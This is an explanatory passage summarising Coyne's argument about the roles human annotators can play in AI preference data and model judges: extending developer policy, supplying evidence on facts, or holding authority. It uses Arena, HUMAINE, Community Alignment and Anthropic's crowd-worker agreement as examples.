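Whether a model judge is wrong to disagree with people depends on what the human votes are meant to represent. Arena's voters disliked refusals, including refusals of harmful requests. A developer who sees annotators as an extension of company policy would count a judge's greater tolerance of refusals as an advantage, and could legitimately reverse the voters' labels. The same tolerance is an error if the developer wants to learn what users want. Human votes are fallible evidence of factual accuracy, so a judge that detects more factual errors than people do should disagree with them. In formatting, there may be no correct answer beyond what people prefer, in which case a judge that favours bold text more than they do is biased.

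Each view also implies a different way of choosing and checking annotators. Coyne argues that developers should choose people who think like them under the extension view, people with relevant knowledge when they want evidence about facts, and a random or representative sample under the authority view. Comparing labels with the developers' own answers is a suitable check only under the extension view. Anthropic's researchers and their crowd workers agreed 63% of the time. That would be a poor result if the workers were meant to extend the researchers' judgement, but not necessarily if they were meant to show what other people prefer.

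High agreement between annotators is likewise a good sign when there is one right answer, but not when the aim is to record a population's differing views. For that aim, the share of people who prefer each answer may be more useful than a single winner, as with Community Alignment's split over lists and paragraphs.

Authority is the hardest role for existing data to fill. Coyne argues that annotators acquire it only as a representative group, and probably only if the developer agrees to be bound by their decisions. Arena's voters are self-selected, so they don't meet the first condition. HUMAINE comes closer because it recruits a balanced sample, but it doesn't oblige any developer to follow the results. A model judge has no such authority, and even with perfect agreement it could only predict what a representative group would decide.

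Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separate dimensions and choosing the appropriate role for annotators in each. A developer might apply its own policy to harmful requests, ask experts about errors, and survey a broad sample of users about tone. HUMAINE's ratings suggest a halo effect, which would make the dimensions hard to separate. To avoid it, different people might have to judge each dimension without seeing the other ratings.
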